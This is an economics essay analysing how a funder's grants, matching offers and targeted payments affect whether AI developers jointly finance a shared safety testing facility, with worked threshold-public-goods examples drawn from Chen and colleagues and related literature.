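A developer that pays 3 needs another 0.8 of benefit to break even. If each additional dollar spent on the facility is worth 20 cents to the developer, the facility has to grow by 4, and the match costs 6. At 15 cents, it has to grow by 5.3, and the match costs 7.3. At 10 cents, it has to grow by 8, to 19. Three developers cannot sustain a total that large, because two of them would be enough to open the facility. A match with two developers would cost 13, more than the 11 that the funder would pay alone.

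At a fee of 3, the match costs the funder less than a grant only if each dollar above the threshold is worth more than about 13 cents to each developer, or two-thirds of the average value of the dollars below it. This condition is hard to meet for a facility that does its most useful work first. The grant costs 11 in all these cases. Even when the condition fails, lowering the fee to 2.2 brings the cost of the match down to 4.4, because a facility of 11 is worth 2.2 to each developer and does not need to grow.

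### Money that breaks up a working coalition

Outside money can also stop a project that would have succeeded without it. Chen and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 9 and three participants. Each can contribute 4 and has a stake of 4/11, so each needs a total of at least 11 to recover its 4. Together they raise 12, which is worth about 4.4 to each of them. If one leaves, the other two raise only 8 and the project fails. All three therefore have a reason to pay, and the project succeeds without outside money.

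If a foundation adds a grant of 2 and all three developers pay, the total is 14. If one leaves, the total is 10, which is still enough for the project to succeed, so each developer would rather be the one that leaves. The other two would not stay either, because a project of 10 is worth only about 3.6 to each of them, less than the 4 each pays. The grant therefore leaves no cooperative equilibrium.

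A one-quarter match has the same effect. It raises the three contributions of 4 to a total of 15, and if one participant leaves, the total falls by 5 to 10. The project can still succeed without any one participant, but it is too small to be worth the contributions of the other two.

Any grant from 1 up to just under 3 leaves no cooperative equilibrium. A grant of 3 restores one, but with only two participants paying. The funder's 3 then replaces the third participant's 4, so the project shrinks from 12 to 11. A match also leaves no cooperative equilibrium at any rate from one-eighth up to just under three-eighths. At three-eighths, it costs the funder 3 and leaves two participants paying, as the grant does. The match is slightly safer because all three participants will still pay when it costs the funder up to just under 1.5, compared with just under 1 for a grant.

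Public money can also displace private money when there is no threshold, but usually more gradually. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, model governments that raise their money by taxing the people who contribute. If the government takes a small fixed sum from a contributor and spends it on the public good, the contributor gives that much less and the good stays the same size. Subsidising gifts, which is the closest equivalent to a match, always enlarges the good in one of their three models, if people want more of both public and private goods as their incomes rise. In the other two, contributors cancel out small government interventions by changing what they give.

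Contributors who choose how much to give can reduce their gifts by a dollar when the government adds a dollar. A developer that faces a fixed fee can only pay it or refuse, so a small amount of outside money can lead to the loss of a large contribution. In Chen and colleagues' example, a grant of 2 causes the project to lose 12 in contributions.

Before offering anything, a funder should therefore find out whether the developers can fund the project themselves. If they can, and the funder still wants a larger facility, the founders could raise the minimum budget along with the grant. With a grant of 2 and a minimum budget of 11, the three contributions of 4 would again be stable, because one departure would leave only 10. This would work only if the developers believed that the founders would refuse to open with 10, even though a facility with a budget of 9 would have been useful.

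## Do unequal stakes change the comparison?

Developers can differ in both their fee (e_i) and their stake in the project (m_i). Each joins only if total funding is at least e_i/m_i, so the member with the highest ratio determines how much total funding a coalition needs. If everyone pays the same fee, that member is the one with the lowest stake. If fees differ, it may be a developer with a high stake and a large fee.

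In the earlier four-developer example, the large developer had the highest stake but also the highest ratio, because its contribution was 9. The three small developers would join at the threshold of 10. The cheapest offer, whether a match or a grant, costs the funder 4 and leaves the large developer out. That developer keeps its 9 and receives a benefit of 5, while the small developers break even.

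### Spreading the same average stake

In the three-developer case, every stake was 0.2, the grant cost 11 and the match cost 6. Suppose instead that developer A has a stake of 0.3, B has 0.2 and C has 0.1. The average stake, the fee of 3 and the threshold of 11 stay the same. A would now join a facility of 11, but B would need one of at least 15 and C one of at least 30.

With a grant, the total has to stay below 14, so only A can join. A pays 3 and the funder pays the other 8. Making the stakes unequal cuts the cost of the grant from 11 to 8, because one developer now has a large enough stake to join at the threshold.

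Unequal stakes make the match more expensive. The two-thirds match reaches 15 only if all three developers pay, and C would pay 3 to get 1.5. Keeping C would require a total of 30, and a match that large would let any two developers open the facility without the third. The funder can drop C and match A and B at a rate of 1.5, which turns their 6 into 15 and costs 9. It could also match A alone at a rate of 8/3, which costs 8, but Chen and colleagues do not allow a rate that high when one developer has a stake of 0.3.

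The table shows this case and several others, all with a threshold of 11 and a fee of 3. The first four rows have an average stake of 0.2 and the last three an average of 0.25.

| Stakes of A, B and C | Cheapest grant | Who pays with the grant | Cheapest match | Who pays with the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 11 | Nobody | 6 | All three |
| 0.21, 0.2, 0.19 | 11 | Nobody | 6.8 | All three |
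| 0.22, 0.2, 0.18 | 10.6 | A | 9 | A and B |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 8 | A | 8, or 9 with the limit on the rate | A, or A and B |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 3 | All three | 3 | All three |
| 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 | 6 | A and B | 6 | All three |
| 0.35, 0.2, 0.2 | 8 | A | 6 | All three |

When the average stake is 0.2, the match's advantage shrinks quickly as the stakes become more unequal. The match can no longer keep all three developers in once the lowest stake falls to about 0.182, and a grant can bring in A once the highest stake passes 0.214. Both changes have happened by the third row, where the stakes are still within 0.02 of the average.

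When stakes average 0.25, making them unequal raises the cost of both instruments. With stakes of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, each costs 6, but the grant brings in only A and B and produces a facility of 12, while a two-thirds match brings in all three developers and produces a facility of 15. A funder that cares about the facility's size should therefore prefer the match. C would prefer the grant, because it would end up with 5.4 by staying out, compared with 3 under the match. Both instruments cost the same when every stake is 0.25, but the match is cheaper by 2 when the stakes are 0.35, 0.2 and 0.2, so unequal stakes can create a saving as well as remove one.

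All these differences come from charging unequal developers the same fee. If the founders instead charge each developer what a facility of 11 is worth to it, stakes of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give fees of 3.3, 2.2 and 1.1, which add up to 6.6. The funder pays the other 4.4 through either instrument, as it would if all three had stakes of 0.2, because only the sum of the stakes matters with these fees. If the founders cannot charge more than 3, A pays 3 and the funder's cost rises to 4.7, still well below 8.

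The funder could get the same result by leaving the fee at 3, giving the facility 2 and paying 0.8 to B and 1.9 to C for joining. That also costs 4.7. (Whom to pay is a harder question when developers doubt that the others will join.)

### The limit on the match rate

Chen and colleagues require the match rate, ρ, to stay below 1/m − 1, where m is the highest stake of any developer. Each dollar that a developer with stake m_i pays adds 1 + ρ dollars to the project, which are worth (1 + ρ) × m_i dollars to that developer. If this is more than a dollar, the developer profits from paying whenever the project succeeds, even if the project would have succeeded without its payment. At a rate of 8/3, for example, developer A, whose stake is 0.3, gets $1.10 in value for every dollar it pays.

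They argue that the limit is mild, since each stake is usually small and funders usually offer between one and three dollars for every dollar contributed. This is convincing for ten developers with stakes of 0.1, whose limit is 9. But three developers with stakes of one-third have a limit of only 2, which a three-to-one match would exceed.

The guarantee that a match never costs more than a grant that brings in a developer also depends on the match rate staying below this limit. One developer with a large stake can remove that guarantee. If the stakes are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the rate has to stay below 1.5, and no match below that rate works. A grant of 8 does bring in the developer with the stake of 0.4.

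In that case, however, the limit is stricter than it needs to be. A match at 8/3 would also bring in the interested developer for 8. This developer would profit from paying even if nobody needed its money, but that doesn't matter because the funder wants it to join. The limit only has to apply to developers outside the coalition, which might otherwise join when the funder planned for them to stay out.

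An unwanted developer can do real damage. Suppose a facility needs 10. A small developer can pay 2 and has a stake of 0.2, and a large one can pay 4 and has a stake of 0.25. A grant of 8 plus the small developer's 2 is enough to open the facility. The large developer stays out because joining would raise the total to only 14, and it needs a total of 16 to recover its 4.

To replace this grant with a match, the funder has to add $4 for each dollar the small developer pays. But at that rate, each dollar the large developer pays adds $5 to the facility, which is worth $1.25 to that developer, so it pays too and the funder owes another 16. A lower rate cannot keep both developers in. Once the total is high enough for the large developer, its own matched contribution is enough to open the facility, so the small one leaves. The cheapest match that works brings in only the large developer and costs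 12, which is 4 more than the grant and 2 more than paying for the whole facility.

The high match rate causes the problem in this example, even though neither developer is especially enthusiastic. The funder needs that rate because the small developer contributes only a fifth of the threshold. A funder should therefore check who else might accept before offering several dollars for each dollar contributed.

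### Developers that pay different amounts

Unequal contributions can also prevent developers with equal stakes from joining the same project. In Chen and colleagues' earlier example with a threshold of 12, developers who pay 5 need a total of at least 14.3, but those who pay 2 leave once it reaches 14. A grant cannot get both groups to take part, because it changes neither limit.

A match can make the project depend on the small contributor. Two large contributors and one small one pay 12 between them. A match at a rate of about 0.19 raises this to 14.3, which is enough for the large ones, and costs the funder about 2.3. If the small contributor leaves, the match raises the remaining 10 to about 11.9, and the project narrowly fails. With a grant of 2.3 instead, the total would be 12.3, and the project would go ahead without the small contributor.

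The match works only at rates between about 0.19 and 0.2. At 0.2, the two large contributors would reach 12 by themselves and the small one would leave. At rates below the range, the large ones would not recover their money. A funder would need to know the stakes to within a percent or so to choose a rate in that range.

The funder might not need to pay anything, because in the full example six small contributors or three large ones can fund the project without help. Spending 2.3 gets a mixed membership, which might be worthwhile for a common standard that both start-ups and large labs should adopt. If there were only two large developers and one small one, the funder would need the match to open the project cheaply. The cheapest grant would bring in only the two large developers and cost 4.3. The match would save the funder 2, because the small developer would contribute that amount.

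As before, changing the fee works better than a matching grant or a direct subsidy. If the large contributors paid 4.2 instead of 5, they would need a total of only 12. Two of them and two small contributors would raise 12.4, and the project would fail if any of the four left, so the mixed coalition would be stable without outside money.

### How hard is it to find the cheapest offer?

If every developer pays the same fee, finding a stable coalition is easy, however much their stakes differ. For each possible coalition size, the founders only have to check the developers with the highest stakes. But when contributions differ, Chen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a stable coalition exists is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed coalition, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve a huge class of other problems with no known fast method. Most computer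 scientists believe no such method exists.

The proof starts from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. In the version used here, both groups must also contain the same number of entries. The list 3, 5, 6, 8 splits into 3 + 8 and 5 + 6. If the 8 becomes a 10, no split works. For a long list of large numbers, there may be no practical way to find out whether a split exists.

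Chen and colleagues turn each list into a set of developers:

1. Each number becomes a developer, whose contribution is a very large fixed sum plus twice the number. Two extra developers contribute slightly less than the others.
2. The stakes are such that every developer needs exactly the same total.
3. That total is only 1 below the point at which the smallest contributor could leave without stopping the project. Since all contributions are whole numbers, a stable coalition that includes the smallest contributor has to hit the total exactly.
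4. The large fixed sums force such a coalition to include both extra developers and exactly half of the others. It hits the total only if the numbers belonging to that half add up to half of the whole list.
5. A coalition without the smallest contributor always raises too little or too much.

A stable coalition therefore exists exactly when the list can be split. The same proof shows why no fast method can guarantee an offer within, say, ten times the lowest cost, unless fast methods exist for all these problems. If the developers need no outside money, the lowest cost is zero, and so is ten times that cost. The method would therefore have to identify every group that needs no outside money.

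This kind of hardness describes how the work grows as a group gets larger, so it hardly matters for a group as small as the leading AI labs. The board of the Frontier Model Forum has one member from each of six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Six companies can form 63 coalitions, few enough to check in a spreadsheet. Even thirty companies can form about a billion, which an ordinary computer can handle.

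Larger groups are often manageable too. Mertens's *The Easiest Hard Problem* describes partition as "pseudo-polynomial", meaning it is hard only when the numbers are very large. If every fee is a multiple of $100,000 and the fees add up to $50 million, the developers can reach at most 500 totals. For each total, a computer can list the developers that would accept it and check whether some of their fees add up to it.

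Chen and colleagues also identify an easy case in which contributions differ only a little. Suppose everyone would pay roughly the same amount and the threshold is about three and a half times that amount. Any coalition without a surplus member then has exactly four members. The method starts with the four largest contributors. If one of them needs more than the four can raise, the method discards that developer permanently, since no other four could raise more, and brings in the next largest contributor. It continues until all four are satisfied or no replacement is left.

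For everything else, they offer an approximation. The method for grants tries each developer's required total in turn:

1. List the developers that would accept this total, meaning that it is large enough for them and that the project would fail if they left.
2. Add them to the coalition from the largest contributor to the smallest, and stop if the next one would take contributions above the total.
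3. Let the funder pay the gap between the contributions and the total.

The method then picks the total with the smallest gap. If it stopped early, the gap is smaller than the contribution of the developer that did not fit. Otherwise, it has included every developer that would accept each total, and the cost is the lowest possible. The cost therefore never exceeds the larger of the lowest possible cost and the largest single contribution.

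An error of that size can be serious for a small group. Suppose only the five large contributors from the last example are available. Each pays 5, and they need a total of 14.3. The method adds two of them and stops, because a third would bring contributions to 15. It then recommends a grant of 4.3. This satisfies the guarantee, because 4.3 is less than 5, but the funder would waste the whole grant, since three contributors would form a stable coalition without it.

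The method for matches is similar, except that step 1 only requires the total to be large enough. Each time the method adds a developer, it calculates the match rate the larger group would need, and it stops if the project could succeed at that rate without the new developer. The same guarantee holds if no stake is above one-half.

The published version can miss offers that work because it chooses the cheapest offer before checking the limit on the rate. With stakes of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it picks the match for A alone, whose rate of 8/3 is above the limit of 2.33, and returns no solution. The match for A and B works at a rate of 1.5, which is within the limit. Removing offers that exceed the limit before choosing the cheapest would fix the problem. With only a few developers, a funder should skip both approximations and check every coalition.

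### When the funder cannot see the stakes

Unknown stakes are a bigger obstacle than computation. Outsiders often cannot see even what the companies contribute. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund, had more than £27 million. It listed OpenAI's new contribution as £5.6 million but gave no figures for Microsoft, Anthropic or Amazon Web Services. The Frontier Model Forum reports a total of $12 million for its AI Safety Fund, without saying how much came from each of the four developers and four philanthropic backers. A company's stake is even harder to observe because it depends on what the company expects to gain from safer rivals and fewer accidents.

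Chen and colleagues acknowledge that stakes may be private and that participants may misreport them, but leave the problem to later work. The three-developer case shows how much a false report could be worth. Suppose each developer's true stake is 0.3. An informed funder would pay 2 with either instrument, and each developer would pay 3 and receive 3.3. If all three report stakes of 0.2 instead, a funder using only grants pays 11, and each developer keeps its 3 and receives 3.3, for a total of 6.3. A funder using a match pays 6, and each developer pays 3 and receives 4.5. The false reports cost the funder an extra 9 with a grant but only 4 with a match, because developers still have to pay under the match.

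A single developer can also gain by understating its stake. If it reports 0.2 and the other two truthfully report 0.3, the cheapest offer with either instrument costs 5 and needs only two payers. If the other two pay, the developer that lied ends with 6.3 instead of 3.3. It cannot be sure they will, because its true stake is also 0.3 and any two of the three could be the payers. The lie succeeds only if the others believe it or if the funder names the developers that have to pay.

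Fees based on stakes make lying even easier. If the facility costs 11, a developer can cut its fee from 3.3 to 2.2 by reporting its stake of 0.3 as 0.2, and the funder makes up the difference. This is a large drawback of tailored fees, which looked cheap when the funder had full information.

Whether people understate or overstate how much they value a public good depends on how their answer affects them. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) describes a poll that asked residents of Davis, California, how much tax they would pay for parks. A resident who wants more parks should exaggerate if the final tax will not depend on the answer, and understate if it will. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (2024) finds that when every participant has to agree, they understate their values if little of the public good would exist without a deal, and overstate them if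 a lot would. A shared facility that nobody has built yet is the first case, so a funder should expect developers to understate their interest.

The textbook describes the Clarke mechanism, a way to get honest answers. Everyone pays a share of the cost that does not depend on their answer. Anyone whose answer changes the decision also pays a tax equal to the loss the change causes the others. Exaggerating or understating can only hurt the person who does it. But the scheme needs an authority that can collect the tax. A government might have that power, while a charity that approaches AI companies does not, and the companies can decline to take part.

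If participation is voluntary, private information can stop a worthwhile project. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement when each participant alone knows what the project is worth to it. They prove, under very mild conditions, that the chance of agreeing on a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the number of participants grows. Three or six developers are far from that limit, but the result is a reason not to require every company in a wide industry to join.

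Simply asking developers about their stakes may reveal nothing if non-payers can't be excluded from the project's benefits. Chang (2020), in *Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games?*, finds that participants' statements then carry no information in any equilibrium. If non-payers can be excluded, talk without binding promises can lead to an efficient result, given enough rounds of discussion. A test facility that kept its detailed findings for members would therefore have a better chance of learning which developers value them, because a developer that claimed not to care could lose access. Talk may also help in other settings. *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games* studies people who each know only their own cost of making a fixed contribution, and works out how much they could gain from yes-or-no messages, numerical messages or open conversation.

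Adding extra money to be safe can backfire when a funder doesn't know what developers will do, as *The Difficulty of Easy Projects* (Dziuda, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2021) shows. In its model, contribution costs vary between people, and a project succeeds if enough of them contribute. For most standard distributions of costs, a valuable project is more likely to succeed if it needs more contributors, because each person has less reason to leave the job to others. A grant that reduces the number needed can therefore make failure more likely. The exception is when extremely high costs are unusually common. A match with the same effect should carry the same risk.

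The funder can avoid false reports by announcing one offer without asking about stakes. It then has to choose which uncertainty to accept. The two-thirds match works only if even the least interested of the three developers has a stake of at least 0.2, while a grant of 8 only needs the most interested one to have a stake of at least 0.273.

If each stake is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, independently of the others, the match can succeed 30 percent of the time and the grant 70 percent. If the possible stakes are instead 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, the match can always succeed, while the grant can still succeed 70 percent of the time. A funder that can rule out very low stakes should therefore choose the match, which also costs 2 less. If it suspects that one of the three developers has almost no interest in the facility, the grant is the safer offer.

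## What does it take to make developers expect success?

The two-thirds match can open the three-developer facility for 6, but no developer will join if each expects the others to stay out. A funder may therefore have to spend more than Chen and colleagues' minimum to make developers expect success.

### Seed money

Charities often announce a large gift before asking the public to donate. Fundraisers call this seed money, and in 1998 Andreoni published a theory of why it works. As List and Lucking-Reiley summarise it, a campaign that has to reach a minimum total can have several equilibria. Without seed money, one of them is that nobody gives, as long as no donor would pay the whole cost alone. Seed money removes this equilibrium once it reduces the remaining cost to an amount that a single donor would be willing to cover.

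To see how much seed money this takes, suppose that the project needs τ in total, that success is worth a fixed amount to each developer, and that developers can pay any amount. Let v be the value of success to the developer who values it most. A grant of δ leaves τ − δ to raise. If nobody else pays, that developer will cover the rest only if it is no more than v, so the grant must be at least τ − v. A match has the same minimum, because a lone developer would pay x, which is at most v, and the funder would have to add the remaining τ − x.

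If each of the three developers values the facility at 2.2, the funder has to provide 11 − 2.2 = 8.8 with either instrument, and slightly more to give the last payer a reason to act. This is twice the 4.4 that made success possible. The funder spends the other 4.4 to avoid relying on the careful reasoning that Bagnoli and Lipman assume.

The funder loses an unconditional grant if the project fails, but pays nothing under a match if no developer contributes. This match would add $4 for every dollar contributed, though, so it needs a cap. If all three developers paid 2.2, an uncapped match would cost the funder 26.4. A cap does no harm here, because the facility's value to the developers is fixed regardless of its size.

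Seed money doesn't settle who will pay the rest. With a grant of 9, any developer would pay the missing 2 if it had to, but each would rather another did. If they cannot talk and each pays with the same probability, that probability is below 5 percent in equilibrium, and the project fails about 87 percent of the time. A funder that covers most of the cost should therefore also name the developer it expects to pay the rest.

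A smaller seed gift may still help when donors are unsure how others see the project. Hatsumi (2009), in *A Coordination Game Model of Charitable Giving and Seed Money Effect*, models many small donors who each have a rough idea of how much the others value the project. A larger seed gift lowers the amount the public has to raise, so more donors think giving is worth the risk. Donations rise steadily with the gift, as they did in List and Lucking-Reiley's field experiment. In other theories Hatsumi reviews, seed money works by showing donors that a charity is good. That effect is probably weak for AI developers, who know more about testing models than most funders do.

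### How confident does each developer have to be?

Under the two-thirds match, a developer just breaks even if both of the others join, so without a refund it has to be certain that both will. A higher match rate helps little, because the total must stay below 16.5. The facility is then worth less than 3.3 to each developer, and each still has to be more than 90 percent sure that both of the others will join.

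*Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* (Sákovics and Steiner, 2012) studies how a funder with too little money to guarantee success should spend what it has. It begins with two players and a project that succeeds only if both join. Suppose that labs A and B must each pay 3 to join, and that success is worth 4 to A and 6 to B. A will join if it is at least 75 percent (3/4) sure that B will, and B will join if it is at least 50 percent (3/6) sure that A will.

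Sákovics and Steiner use risk dominance to predict whether the labs will join. This criterion selects the equilibrium that requires less optimism. Joining is risk-dominant if the two required confidence levels add up to less than 100 percent. Here they add up to 125, so the labs will probably stay out.

The funder can bring the sum down to 100 by paying either lab. Paying A 1 cuts A's cost to 2, so A needs to be only 50 percent sure that B will join. Paying B instead takes 1.5, because B's cost has to fall to 1.5 to bring its required confidence down to 25 percent. Paying A is cheaper because A gains less from success, so each dollar reduces A's required confidence by more. To make either lab join regardless of what the other did, the funder would have to pay it 3.

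The limit of 100 percent comes from an argument by Carlsson and van Damme (1993), which Sákovics and Steiner adapt. Suppose each lab privately estimates how promising the project is, with a small random error, and joins if its estimate is above some cutoff. If both labs have the same cutoff, a lab whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff thinks the other's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it is 50 percent sure that the other will join. If B has a lower cutoff than A, then A at its cutoff is more than 50 percent sure that B will join, and B at its own cutoff is less than 50 percent sure that A will join, by the same amount. The two percentages always add up to 100, however small the errors are. Economists call this kind of model a global game.

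Labs that negotiate for months can learn far more about each other than this model allows. Risk dominance predicts behavior better when developers cannot talk to each other or do not believe each other's promises.

### Which developer should the funder pay first?

Sákovics and Steiner's full model has many small participants. Each has a cost of joining, c, a benefit from success, b, and a weight, w, which is its influence on whether the project succeeds. The weights add up to 1, and the project succeeds if the combined weight of those who join reaches a threshold. Nobody knows the exact threshold, but everyone has a good private estimate of it.

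When the errors in these estimates are very small, whether participants join depends on the weighted average of the confidence each one needs, c/b. If that average is 60 percent, they join only when the project could succeed with less than 40 percent of the total weight. A project that needs nearly everyone is therefore the hardest to start, even when success would be worth a lot to each participant.

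A payment of s lowers a participant's cost to c − s, which reduces the average by w × s/b. Each dollar therefore lowers the average most when it goes to the participant with the highest ratio of w to b. The cheapest scheme covers that participant's entire cost, then moves to the next highest ratio until the average is low enough, and pays the remaining participants nothing.

The funder looks for participants that matter a lot to the others but are little affected by what the others do. A participant with a low b has little reason to respond when others join, so only a direct payment will get it to join. Participants with a high b respond strongly once they expect the paid ones to join. Sákovics and Steiner compare this with shopping malls, which give large rent discounts to department stores because these stores bring customers to the smaller shops but gain little from the customers those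 shops attract. Bernstein and Winter (2010), in *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities*, cite data showing that such stores occupy over 58 percent of the leasable space in malls and pay only 10 percent of the rent.

If every dollar counts equally towards a test facility, a developer's weight w is proportional to its fee, which is also its cost c. Ranking developers by w/b therefore gives the same order as ranking them by c/b, the confidence each developer needs. A small developer that pays 3 and gains 4 would come before a large one that pays 6 and gains 10. Weight and cost can differ more for a common reporting standard, because a developer with many users could strongly influence whether others adopt the standard even if adopting it costs that developer very little.

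Founders may be able to do the same thing without a funder. In the two-lab example, the fees total 6 and success is worth 6 to B, so B could pay nearly all of A's fee as well as its own and still gain slightly. Sákovics and Steiner find that a planner with no money of its own should use the same ranking, taxing the participants with the lowest ratios to pay those with the highest.

The full model treats every participant as small, so it suits a broad industry standard better than a project run by a few leading labs. Sákovics and Steiner cite other work in which a single large currency trader strongly influences many small ones. If that also holds for AI, an early public commitment from one of the largest labs could matter more than the ranking indicates.

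### When developers outside the project also benefit

The benefit b is only the extra gain a developer gets by joining. If outsiders also gain when the project succeeds, Sákovics and Steiner subtract the outsiders' gain from the members' gain. In the two-lab example there was nothing to subtract, because the project failed if either lab stayed out.

Suppose instead that a facility would open even without one particular developer. Success is worth 6 to that developer, of which 5 comes from a lower risk of accidents and 1 from detailed findings that only members see. It gets the 5 whether or not it joins, so its b is 1, while its fee is 3. It will stay out even if it is sure the facility will open, so raising its confidence won't persuade it to join. The funder would have to pay it at least 2.

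Hatsumi makes a similar point about large fundraising campaigns, where no single gift decides the outcome. Expectations matter only if donors get something that non-donors don't, such as satisfaction from giving or access to what the money pays for.

Sákovics and Steiner's ranking is therefore useful when the benefits reserved for members are worth more than the fee, or when a project needs every developer. The shared testing body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could meet the second condition if it could not open without all three. Once it could operate without one of them, each developer's reason to join would depend mostly on what the body offers only to members.

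### Paying for certainty

A funder can also remove the equilibrium in which no developer joins. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines what happens when a principal (the party making the offers) cannot steer participants to the equilibrium it prefers, or cannot offer them different terms. *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2024) illustrates the problem with two identical agents. An agent that joins loses 1 if the other also joins and 2 if it doesn't. Paying each agent 1 makes "both join" an equilibrium, but "neither joins" is one too. If the principal instead pays one agent 2, that agent will join whatever the other does, so the other needs only 1. This raises the total payment from 2 to 3 and gives identical agents different amounts.

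Economists call this approach divide and conquer. The principal puts the participants in order and offers each one enough to make joining worthwhile even if everyone earlier in the order joins and everyone later stays out. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024), a lecture on results from 2004, extends the idea to teams of workers. If each additional worker who makes an effort raises the chance of success by more than the one before, any lowest-cost scheme that guarantees effort pays each worker a different amount. A threshold project has a similar structure, because the early contributions achieve nothing until the last one needed is made.

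For the three-developer facility, the funder could give the project 2 and pay two of the developers 3 each to cover their fees, so that they lose nothing by joining. The third developer is then pivotal and needs only the 0.8 subsidy from the earlier combined offer. This costs the funder 8.8, plus a trivial amount to ensure that no developer is indifferent. Seed money costs the same because in both cases the funder pays for everything except the 2.2 that one developer will pay to save the facility.

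| Funder's offer | Funder pays if all three join | Can the facility still fail to open? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grant of 2, plus 0.8 to each developer | 4.4 | Yes |
| Match at two-thirds | 6 | Yes |
| Direct grant of 2, plus 3 to two developers and 0.8 to the third | 8.8 | No |
| Direct grant of 11 | 11 | No |

Raising the match rate enough to provide the same guarantee would be expensive. A developer that joined alone would recover its 3 only if total funding reached 15, so the funder would have to add $4 for each dollar the developer paid. This would cost the funder 12 if one developer paid and 36 if all three did.

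The value of paying an extra 4.4 for certainty depends on how well the developers can coordinate by themselves. Bernstein and Winter cite experiments in which groups that would have gained by joining together typically got stuck with nobody joining. If the developers can meet and name who will pay, as van de Kragt and colleagues' successful groups did, the offer of 4.4 may be enough.

When participants differ, the order in which the funder pays them affects the total cost. In Bernstein and Winter's two-agent example, suppose that each agent gives up 3 by joining, and that the first gains 2 from the second's presence while the second gains only 1 from the first's. If the funder pays the second agent the full 3, the first needs only 1, and the total is 4. Paying the first in full instead raises the total to 5. If the gains are 2.5 and 0.5, the best order costs only 3.5, although the gains still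 add up to 3. Bernstein and Winter mention a standards agency seeking firms to adopt a new standard as one case where such differences matter.

Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, finds that for public goods nobody can withhold, the funder should first pay the participants that value the good least, however important their contributions are. Suppose the three developers have stakes of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the funder gives the facility 2 and covers the fees of the two less interested developers, the most interested one gains 3.3 by paying 3 and needs no payment. The funder spends 8 in total, compared with 9.9 if it leaves the least interested developer until last.

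Chan also proves that divide and conquer is the best approach under any assumption about the participants' behaviour that is at least as pessimistic as a certain benchmark. With two players and two choices each, that benchmark is risk dominance. A principal therefore doesn't have to know exactly how pessimistic the participants are. But Chan's principal can charge participants as well as pay them, so it can recover some of the money from those who gain most. A charitable foundation could do that only if the founders agreed to raise those developers' fees.

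Large contributors may be the cheapest to convince if nobody knows how much money the project needs. *Raising Capital from Heterogeneous Investors* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2018) studies a firm that needs an unknown amount of capital, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 units. One investor has 10 units and another has 20, and each could earn 10 percent elsewhere. The firm pays a return only if the project succeeds.

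If the firm signs up the small investor first, the project has a one-third chance of success with that investor alone, so the firm has to promise a return of 30 percent. It can then offer the large investor 10 percent, for a total cost of 5. If the firm signs up the large investor first, the chance of success is two-thirds, so a return of 15 percent is enough. The small investor then accepts 10 percent, and the total cost is 4. Shifting 4 units of capital from the small investor to the large one lowers the cost further, to 3.6.

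This reasoning applies only when the threshold is uncertain. If everyone knows that a facility needs 11 and the largest developer can pay only 5, that developer cannot fund it alone and is no easier to convince than the others. The firm in Halac and colleagues' example more closely resembles founders raising money for a facility whose computing costs are still unclear.

Any such scheme has to be public. The third developer pays only because it knows that the funder has already made joining worthwhile for the other two. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when they are public, but not when they are private and participants who receive an unexpected offer do not change their beliefs about what the others were offered. However, a developer that sees a funder paying its rival's whole fee may refuse to join until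 it gets the same terms.

### Smaller, equal payments

Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, argues that a funder doesn't need to make anyone certain to join, and that identical players should receive identical subsidies. In his two-player example, each player should receive just enough to be willing to join if it thinks the other is equally likely to join or stay out. That subsidy is c − b/2, where c is the cost of joining and b is the gain if both join. For two labs that each pay 3 and gain 4, it is 1 each, or 2 in total, while making one of them certain to join would cost 3.

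When the benefits are 4 and 6, Heijmans's formula gives 1 to A and nothing to B, which matches Sákovics and Steiner's answer. But when the benefits are 4 and 5, Sákovics and Steiner would pay A 1.4 and B nothing, while Heijmans would pay A 1 and B 0.5.

Heijmans attributes the difference to what the funder knows. In Sákovics and Steiner's model, the funder already knows which outcome it wants. In Heijmans's model, the funder wants the players to join only if the project is worth doing, but it has to announce its payments before anyone knows whether it is. A very large payment could then bring one player into a project that the other rightly avoids. This is a realistic worry for a test facility whose tests nobody has developed yet.

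The same approach applies to the three-developer facility with a grant of 2. A developer that thinks it equally likely that none, one or both of the others will join sees a one-third chance that both will. Its expected gain from joining is a third of 2.2, or about 0.73, so it needs a payment of about 2.27. Paying that to all three brings the funder's total to 8.8, the same as divide and conquer. With stakes of 0.3, the total would be 7.7 with equal payments and 8 with divide and conquer.

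Equal payments avoid the resentment that unequal ones might cause, but they offer less protection against pessimism. A developer that is sure the others will stay out still loses 0.73 by joining alone, so "nobody joins" remains an equilibrium if the developers have no private doubts about the project. Heijmans's result relies on small doubts of this kind to rule out that equilibrium. Divide and conquer works even when every developer expects those later in the order to stay out.

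### Why a uniform match is a poor way to reduce doubt

A uniform match pays in proportion to contributions, so developers that pay the same fee get the same match, even if one is confident and another is close to refusing. In the two-lab example, the founders could use a one-quarter match to lower both fees from 3 to 2.4. A would then need to be 60 percent sure that B would join, and B 40 percent sure that A would, a total of 100 percent. The match costs the funder 1.2, compared with 1 for paying A directly.

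The more the labs differ, the more money the match wastes on the lab that needed less help. In the table, each lab's fee starts at 3 and the benefits always add up to 10.

| Benefit to A and B | Payment to A alone | Match that lowers both fees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 6 | 1 | 1.2 |
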